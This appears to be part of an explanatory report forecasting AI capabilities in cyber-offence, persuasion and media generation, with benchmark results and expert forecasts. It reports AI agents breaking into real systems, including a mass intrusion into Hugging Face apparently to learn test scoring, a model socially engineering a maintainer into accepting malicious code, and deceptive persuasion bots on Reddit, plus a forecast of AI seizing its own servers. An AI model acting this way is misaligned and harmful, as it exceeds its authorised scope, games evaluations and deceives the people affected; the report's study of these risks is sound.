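| Audiovisual generation | Ratings based on people's preferences | Surveys about particular products | Ratings usually rank models against each other, not against people |
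| Persuasion | Opinion change in experiments | Mainly judgement | Experiments differ in topic, audience and method |

Self-improvement has the longest record, since METR's time horizons go back to 2019 and mostly cover the technical work that AI research involves.

For cyber-offence, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a Cyber ECI in June 2026. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had not been visible on several older benchmarks because both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions that such indices are scaled to rise at the same pace as the general ECI, so they can show a sudden jump in one field but not whether that field is advancing faster than AI in general over the long run.

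Rankings of image and video generators usually come from people choosing the better of two outputs. A common way to turn these choices into ratings is the Elo system from chess, in which a 100-point lead means that people prefer one generator's output about 64% of the time. The ECI excludes such ratings because it requires scores between 0 and 1. A rising rating shows that new generators beat old ones, but it can't show when they match professional film-makers unless the comparisons include human work. Forecasters can instead ask researchers directly when AI will match human professionals. Grace and colleagues, for instance, asked when AI would be able to produce a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new release.

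Persuasion is harder to measure on a single scale. Researchers typically ask people for their opinion, let them read a message or talk to a model, and ask again. Within one experiment, a team can test several generations of models on the same questions and get a series of comparable results. Combining results from different experiments is riskier, because moving people three percentage points on an obscure tax rule is much easier than moving them that far on abortion.

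## Does AI already exceed human experts in cyber-offence?

AI already exceeds human experts in some parts of cyber-offence. By late 2026, the best models could solve security exercises that take specialists a working day or more, find flaws in widely used software that its developers had missed, and take over a well-secured test network for less than $200. But nobody was defending that network, and the AI-assisted attacks that British officials have seen so far exploit familiar weaknesses.

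### Set exercises

Security professionals practise and compete on *capture-the-flag* exercises. They solve each one by retrieving a short piece of text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. These exercises are convenient for testing AI because a computer can check the answer instantly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed 50% of them. A few months earlier, a model had for the first time completed an expert-level task, which typically needs more than ten years' experience. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of AISI's expert-level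 exercises, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

That score doesn't prove that Mythos is better than the average expert. A task counts as expert-level because it takes long experience to have a good chance of completing it, and experts may fail some of these tasks too.

The benchmark Cybench allows a firmer comparison with humans. It consists of 40 problems from four professional competitions, each solved by at least one human team. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports that the fastest team's time on each problem ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that Mythos was the first model to solve every problem. Mythos therefore matched the combined successes of all the competing teams, but this result doesn't show how its speed and cost compared with theirs.

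Scores on tests that use older flaws can be misleading. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a later model, got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But it scored 39% on a newer version with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model's training data may have covered the older flaws, or the recent ones may be harder.

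### Cyber time horizons

AISI also uses its exercises to calculate a time horizon by METR's method, but at a success rate of 80%. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The first rate is a little under threefold growth a year, and the second is almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the faster figure. The choice of period may explain some of the difference, because AISI's 2025 chart goes back to early 2023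 and includes the slower years before reasoning models.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it can't measure their horizons precisely because they nearly saturated its tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. The jump was still clearly large. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon would take almost two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours.

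AISI obtained these results with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, and it also causes some of the failures needed to calculate a horizon. When AISI removes it, success rates are too high to calculate one. The published horizons therefore reflect a small token budget and understate what models can do. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the cap probably also makes progress look slower than it is. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the results. In 2025 AISI's improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic version needed.

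Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured 50% horizons on 291 tasks with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. It grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026.

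Those two models had a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace, from the same model. A cyber horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget.

AISI's estimate of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 are close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks since late 2024. The agreement is useful because the tasks and human experts differ, but the estimates are not independent, since all three groups tested many of the same companies' models.

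People disagree about whether the models of spring 2026 broke with the trend. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told Congress that the models' abilities were in line with long-term trends and should have surprised no one. His main numerical evidence is a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%.

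Extending that forecast in log-odds gives a score of 93% in about June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That supports Meserole's view of software engineering. The security results suggest a bigger jump, because Mythos beat both of AISI's trends and was about seven months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mythos probably improved more at security than at programming in general, so a forecaster who followed only programming scores would have missed part of the change.

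### Finding unknown flaws

A capture-the-flag exercise always has a solution, but someone looking for a new flaw in real software doesn't know whether one exists. Meserole traces AI's record of finding such flaws back to 2024, when an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a common database program. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using the models of the time, and Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20. GPT-6 Astra found two more on its own while OpenAI was testing it on recently disclosed flaws, according to SecurityWeek.

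Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' security skills, describes a more systematic test in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The firm set challenges on real software and hardware. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

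Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what is hard for AI. The elite challenges are still too hard for Astra.

By one measure, AI has already outperformed humans, because it has found flaws that the software's developers and reviewers had missed. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, partly because a list of discoveries leaves out the searches that found nothing. Showing that AI exceeds the best human researchers would require giving both the same software, the same time and a comparable budget, then counting the flaws each found and how many of their reports were false alarms.

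### Taking over a whole network

An attacker trying to control a company's network has to complete many steps in order, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. In its 2025 report, AISI found that models were increasingly able to reach the first of nine flags on one range but seldom reached the second or third.

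AISI's next range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. AISI reported that in April Mythos became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all attempts. GPT-5.5 became the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presents this as a sign that more than one company's models had improved.

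A newer version of Mythos then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first success on that range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because each version made only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about one time in five.

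AISI's December results are much clearer. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's new range, Zero Energy, which tests whether a model can find its own way into a company network with stronger security and no planted weakness. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

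Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions, with 95% confidence. The price of $168 is also far below what a security professional would charge, since at $100 an hour it would pay for only about an hour and 40 minutes of work.

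Completion rates give poor early warning, as the jump from no successes to a perfect record shows. A model that can do nine-tenths of an attack scores zero, the same as one that can do a tenth. The average number of steps completed, as measured on The Last Ones, shows progress sooner.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes three conditions that limit what can be concluded from the result: no security team was watching, the model's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

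The safeguards affect anyone using the public version. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one such request in twelve still succeeds, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. The setup error is harder to assess because it gave the models access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

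The absence of defenders is probably the most important limitation. An attacker in an unwatched network can be conspicuous, fail and try again. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which in a monitored network would give a security team time to notice the intrusion and shut it down. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. Anthropic has entered Claude in cyber-defence competitions against human teams. These involve opponents and last several days, but they test a different skill from breaking in.

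So the models have outperformed the human designers and reviewers who tried to build a network without an easy way in. We don't yet know how they compare with a skilled human attack team facing skilled human defenders.

### Break-ins and attacks in the field

During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI agents using models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems without anyone intending it, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. They mostly used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

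In the largest known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four break-ins by Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents show that agents can break into some real organisations, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate because the targets weren't chosen as a representative sample.

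Criminal use has grown more slowly than the test scores. In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). AI gave attackers speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost, but the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability beyond what they could typically get already.

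Many of these attackers use cheap open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if that lag held, open models would match it around May 2027. Astra's safeguards would then offer much less protection.

By mid-November, more than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026, over double the previous year's total, according to the technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

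If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. The number of attacks may not double, since criminals may use one flaw against thousands of victims and another only once. Some flaws recorded in 2026 may also not be exploited until later.

Faster discovery helps defenders if they patch the flaws before attackers exploit them. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks to grow anyway, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Meserole is more optimistic about defence and points out that AI can also write and test patches, but he too thinks organisations with small security budgets are especially exposed.

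### How the forecasts have done

The most detailed dated forecast of AI's cyber abilities is Dean's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. Dean expected the best model inside a leading company to solve 80% of Cybench by December 2025 and all of it by December 2026. Mythos solved all of it by April 2026, about eight months early. The comparison is inexact because Dean's forecast allowed ten answers per problem and required the AI to cost no more than people would.

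Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", a 50% time horizon based on how long tasks take a top team of five professionals. He predicted a horizon of five hours, or 25 hours of individual work, for December 2026. The newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones, which takes professionals about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts, so his forecast looks roughly right or a little slow. We can't properly settle this, because Dean meant real hacking tasks with loosely defined goals, and The Last Ones is a range with a fixed objective, which makes it easier.

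Dean's later figures rise much faster than any measured trend. The right-hand column shows when the horizon would reach the same levels if it started at five hours in December 2026 and doubled every 4.7 months, the doubling time AISI estimated in February.

| Hacking horizon | Dean's date | Date at a constant 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | April 2027 | About autumn 2027 |
| 400 hours | August 2027 | About mid-2029 |
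| 200,000 hours | December 2027 | About the end of 2032 |

The last step in Dean's forecast requires nine doublings in four months, or about one every two weeks. He assumes that hacking ability keeps pace with AI research, which he expects AI to have made 1,000 times faster by December 2027. His 2027 dates therefore depend mainly on his forecast of self-improvement, and success with Cybench in 2026 does little to confirm them.

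Dean also drew on a January 2025 poll of about ten people at a security forecasting session. On average, they thought an AI would need a hacking horizon of 271 days before it could take control of the servers it runs on in a well-protected data centre. Dean treats this as roughly 3,000 working hours and projects that AI will reach it around October 2027. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, AI would reach it in mid-2030. The sample is tiny, and the respondents were guessing about defences that companies had yet to build.

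AISI gave no date for Zero Energy, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models solved it the first time AISI tested them. This surprised AISI even though it had already published the accelerating trends and knew more about the range than any outside forecaster.

Government forecasts have mostly concerned attacks, not test results. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. The surge in repairs came quickly, but as late as 3 November experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC reported the increase in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. Part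 of the warning therefore came true within about five months, though through familiar weaknesses instead of new kinds of attack. This fits the expectation in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, or by about November 2028. Judging this still-open forecast will require agreement on how much of an attack AI has to carry out, since "AI-powered" could describe an attack run entirely by an agent or one by a criminal who asked a chatbot for help.

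## Are AI systems more persuasive than people?

In short text conversations, the best AI systems are more persuasive than people. By late 2025 they were changing minds more than champion debaters did, and by spring 2026 they had also beaten professional canvassers. But their lead over these experts is only about five points on a 100-point scale, and most of the effect disappears within months. Outside experiments, a persuader also has to get people to listen, and AI has achieved much less there.

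### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as one about a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader who argues for the statement. Researchers randomly assign participants to talk to an AI, talk to a person or join a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the conversations.

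Researchers need the control group because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 64 after a chat with an AI, from 50 to 59 after a chat with a person, and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The AI's effect is 13 percentage points, the person's is 8, and the AI leads by 5. These are points on the agreement scale, not percentages of people persuaded. An average of 13 could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. Some teams also contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasts.

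Professional persuaders are harder to beat than ordinary people. "Superhuman" persuasion can mean either having a larger average effect than the best human persuaders or persuading people whom no human could persuade. Average effects can't establish the second, because an AI might get a higher average just by shifting persuadable people a little further.

### From laypeople to champion debaters

Early comparisons found AI and people about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling et al., 2025) pooled seven studies and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied widely between the studies, and chance could not explain about three-quarters of that variation.

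*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of these opponents, both human and AI, were given personal information about the person they were debating. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement than a human without it, which means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81), leaving out ties. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than the human's, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher.

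Personal information therefore seemed to make GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, however, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. With the error fixed, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07).

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people who were paid for persuading successfully, since people in experiments may not otherwise try very hard. Of the 1,242 participants, some took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers, while others earned money for talking them into a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer being argued for 67.5% of the time with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with a human. Claude's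 lead was largest when it argued for wrong answers (46% against 35%). DeepSeek v3 did not do significantly better than humans overall.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, made the most demanding comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI competed with five groups of humans to change opinions on British policy issues, in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes.

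| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

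The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance.

The AI also outperformed the best individual human, with an estimated effect of 13.9 points compared with 9.9. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. AI is therefore superhuman at this task in the same sense that it is at chess. It is unknown whether the AI persuaded anyone whom no human could have persuaded, because each participant met only one persuader in a given conversation.

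The chat format favoured the AI. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers had disabled pasting, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead in text may therefore not carry over to spoken conversation, where it couldn't deliver words as quickly.

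The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but telling them might not protect them from being persuaded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply but only some participants were told it was an AI. Those participants argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. The topics included minor ones, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may resist more when the subject matters to them.

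### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p, three times as much. However, people may be much more careful with £100 of their own money than with a £1 bonus.

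AI can also get people to take political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults in which models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The experiments did not include human persuaders for comparison.

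The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and approach, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although 15 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Of eight strategies, arguing with facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a model that shifts opinions by five points on a scale will gain a similar number of votes or sales.

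*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the possible causes directly, testing 19 models on 76,977 British participants across 707 political issues.

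| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their *post-training*, the stage after pretraining when developers shape a model's behaviour. The third row describes post-training aimed at persuasion. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Someone without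 a large budget could therefore build a persuasive system that no AI company monitors.

Personalisation helped little, despite widespread worry about messages tailored to individual voters. The number of factual claims mattered much more, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. In the experiments with experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. But the slowed-down AI also wrote shorter messages and took longer to reply, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves were responsible.

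Many of the claims were wrong, and the more persuasive settings usually produced more errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The average share of inaccurate claims was 16%.

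The false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, the false claims appear because a model that makes a great many claims runs out of accurate ones. They hardly reduce its persuasiveness, because people in the later experiments could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

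### Can the scaling trend give a date?

The first row of the table comes from a fitted line, which can be written as:

*E* = *E*₀ + 1.59 · log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀)

*E* is the persuasive effect, in points, of a model trained with computation *C*, and *E*₀ is the effect of a reference model trained with computation *C*₀. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each additional 1.59 points requires ten times as much training computation.

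Suppose training computation grows fourfold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is about 0.60, so the effect would grow by 0.60 × 1.59, or just under one point a year. At that rate, AI would take nearly five years to gain another 4.6 points, the size of its lead over the debaters before coaching. The uncertainty in the slope (1.07 to 2.13) gives a range of about three and a half to seven years.

Even that range is too narrow, because the line fits worst for the models that AI companies post-trained, which matter most. Among these, the gain per tenfold increase in computation was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so size may have made no difference. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger. It also beat the older GPT-4o by more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation, although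 OpenAI had released the two versions less than eight months apart. A forecaster would need a trend for post-training, which nobody has measured.

The line also has no upper limit, but the opinion scale stops at 100, so someone who starts at 80 can rise by only 20 points. In the experiments with experts, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed with the policy relatively little and 3.7 points among those who agreed relatively strongly. Hackenburg and colleagues think the second lead may be smaller partly because those people had less room to move. There may also be a psychological limit, if some beliefs are so tied to a person's identity or experience that no argument will change them, but the experiments haven't yet found one.

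The persuasive gains from larger models may run out sooner in some formats than in others. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* based its finding on short written messages, but suggested that larger models might do better in dialogue. In the 2025 experiments, chatting was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

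### Lasting effects and long relationships

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still kept 36% to 42% of the original change. The effects were much smaller after a longer wait. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their experiments with experts, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

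A shift of 1.9 points is arguably small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and many people now talk to chatbots every day. If the lasting effects added up, five such conversations would move someone by more than nine points, but nobody has yet tested whether they do.

In the quiz experiment, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point with each question, mainly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people had seen through one of these attempts, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Seeing through a human made no significant difference. A long relationship may therefore make an AI more persuasive if it is usually right, but less persuasive if people catch it misleading them.

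Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that honesty needn't limit an AI's persuasiveness much. The easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both them and the persuader, then present true evidence for it. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be far better than people at finding such actions, so Binder expects honest persuasion alone to become substantially superhuman. Whether it does depends on how many such actions people currently miss. There may be plenty in business, but fewer in an election, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

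### Persuasion outside experiments

Experiments pay people for their attention, which campaigns and advertisers usually can't do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from only 1.7% of them. Even if every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in the experiments, with an average shift of 12.9 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points. A fair comparison between AI and people would also need the response rate for human canvassers sending similar messages.

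Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Many things affect elections and the accuracy of polls, so that result could easily hide a modest effect of AI. AI also persuades best in conversation, rather than through advertisements. Tadepalli describes experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which talking to an AI moved voters several times as much as a typical political advertisement does.

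AI was persuasive in at least one test outside a paid survey. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of human users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry. However, people on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so they are an unusually willing audience.

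AISI concluded in December 2025 that models' growing persuasiveness had not yet increased real-world belief in misinformation. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. This kind of persuasion only has to work on one person, so opinion polls would not reveal it.

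### Forecasts and where they stand

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", but he gave no date. If beating champion debaters in text chats counts as superhuman persuasion, AI reached it in late 2025, while it was still weaker than experts at many other kinds of work. The forecast remains open if the term means persuading people whom no human could persuade.

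In July 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could become more persuasive than even elite humans because it can produce so much information almost instantly. Several of the same researchers tested this within months and found that AI beat elite debaters, apparently for that reason. In its December 2025 report, AISI expected further gains to come more from better post-training than from larger models. No published experiment has yet measured the effects of post-training and model size separately for the models released since.

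Linch uses a much broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, holding the public's attention and creating new ideologies. In October 2026, Linch placed AI between the median person and the median professional by this definition, giving real-world evidence more weight than experiments. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), published in December, forecasts that AI is "reasonably likely" to go well beyond the best humans in the near future. This would be a large jump from the October estimate, but the forecast is hard to score because it gives no year or numerical probability.

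A checkable forecast would specify the audience, the human opponents, the medium and the delay before the final measurement. One example could be that, by the end of 2028, an AI will still have a five-point lead over professional persuaders six months after a single text conversation. The nearest existing measurement is a lead of 1.5 points over all the human persuaders as a group.

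## How close are AI-made images, sound and video to human work?

AI-made portraits, voices, songs and short video clips can often pass for human work, especially when someone picks the best examples. Feature films are much further behind. Two films with fully AI-made images reached cinemas in late 2026, but people did much of the work.

"Human level" can mean three things here. The first is that people can't tell an AI-made item from a real photograph or recording. The second is that audiences prefer it to professional work. The third and most demanding is that a system can turn a brief into a finished song, advertisement or film. Meeting one standard is weak evidence of meeting the others. For example, a dull holiday snap can easily pass for real without appealing to anyone, and audiences can love a cartoon that doesn't look real.

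Most of the evidence comes from tests of whether people can tell AI-made media from real media. Participants typically judge one item at a time, and half the items are real, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Each figure below is dated because it applies only to the generators tested, and generators improve quickly.

### Why length and control are difficult

Many image, sound and video generators use *diffusion*. During training, the developer adds random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the user's text. A video generator does this to all the frames of a clip together, which helps a face or a table stay the same from one frame to the next. The computation needed rises steeply with length. If the model compares every part of a clip with every other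 part, a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. Film-makers therefore usually join short clips, and each new clip has to match the faces, rooms and lighting of the last. A 100-minute film made from eight-second clips needs 750 of them. The results are hard to control because a sentence leaves most details of a scene open. The model fills them in differently each time, and a request to change one detail can alter others.

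### Still images and faces

People were fairly good at recognising AI portraits from mid-2025. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each. Some were real photographs, and the others were imitations that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2%. It was 88.5% among people in their twenties and 65.9% among those in their sixties, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

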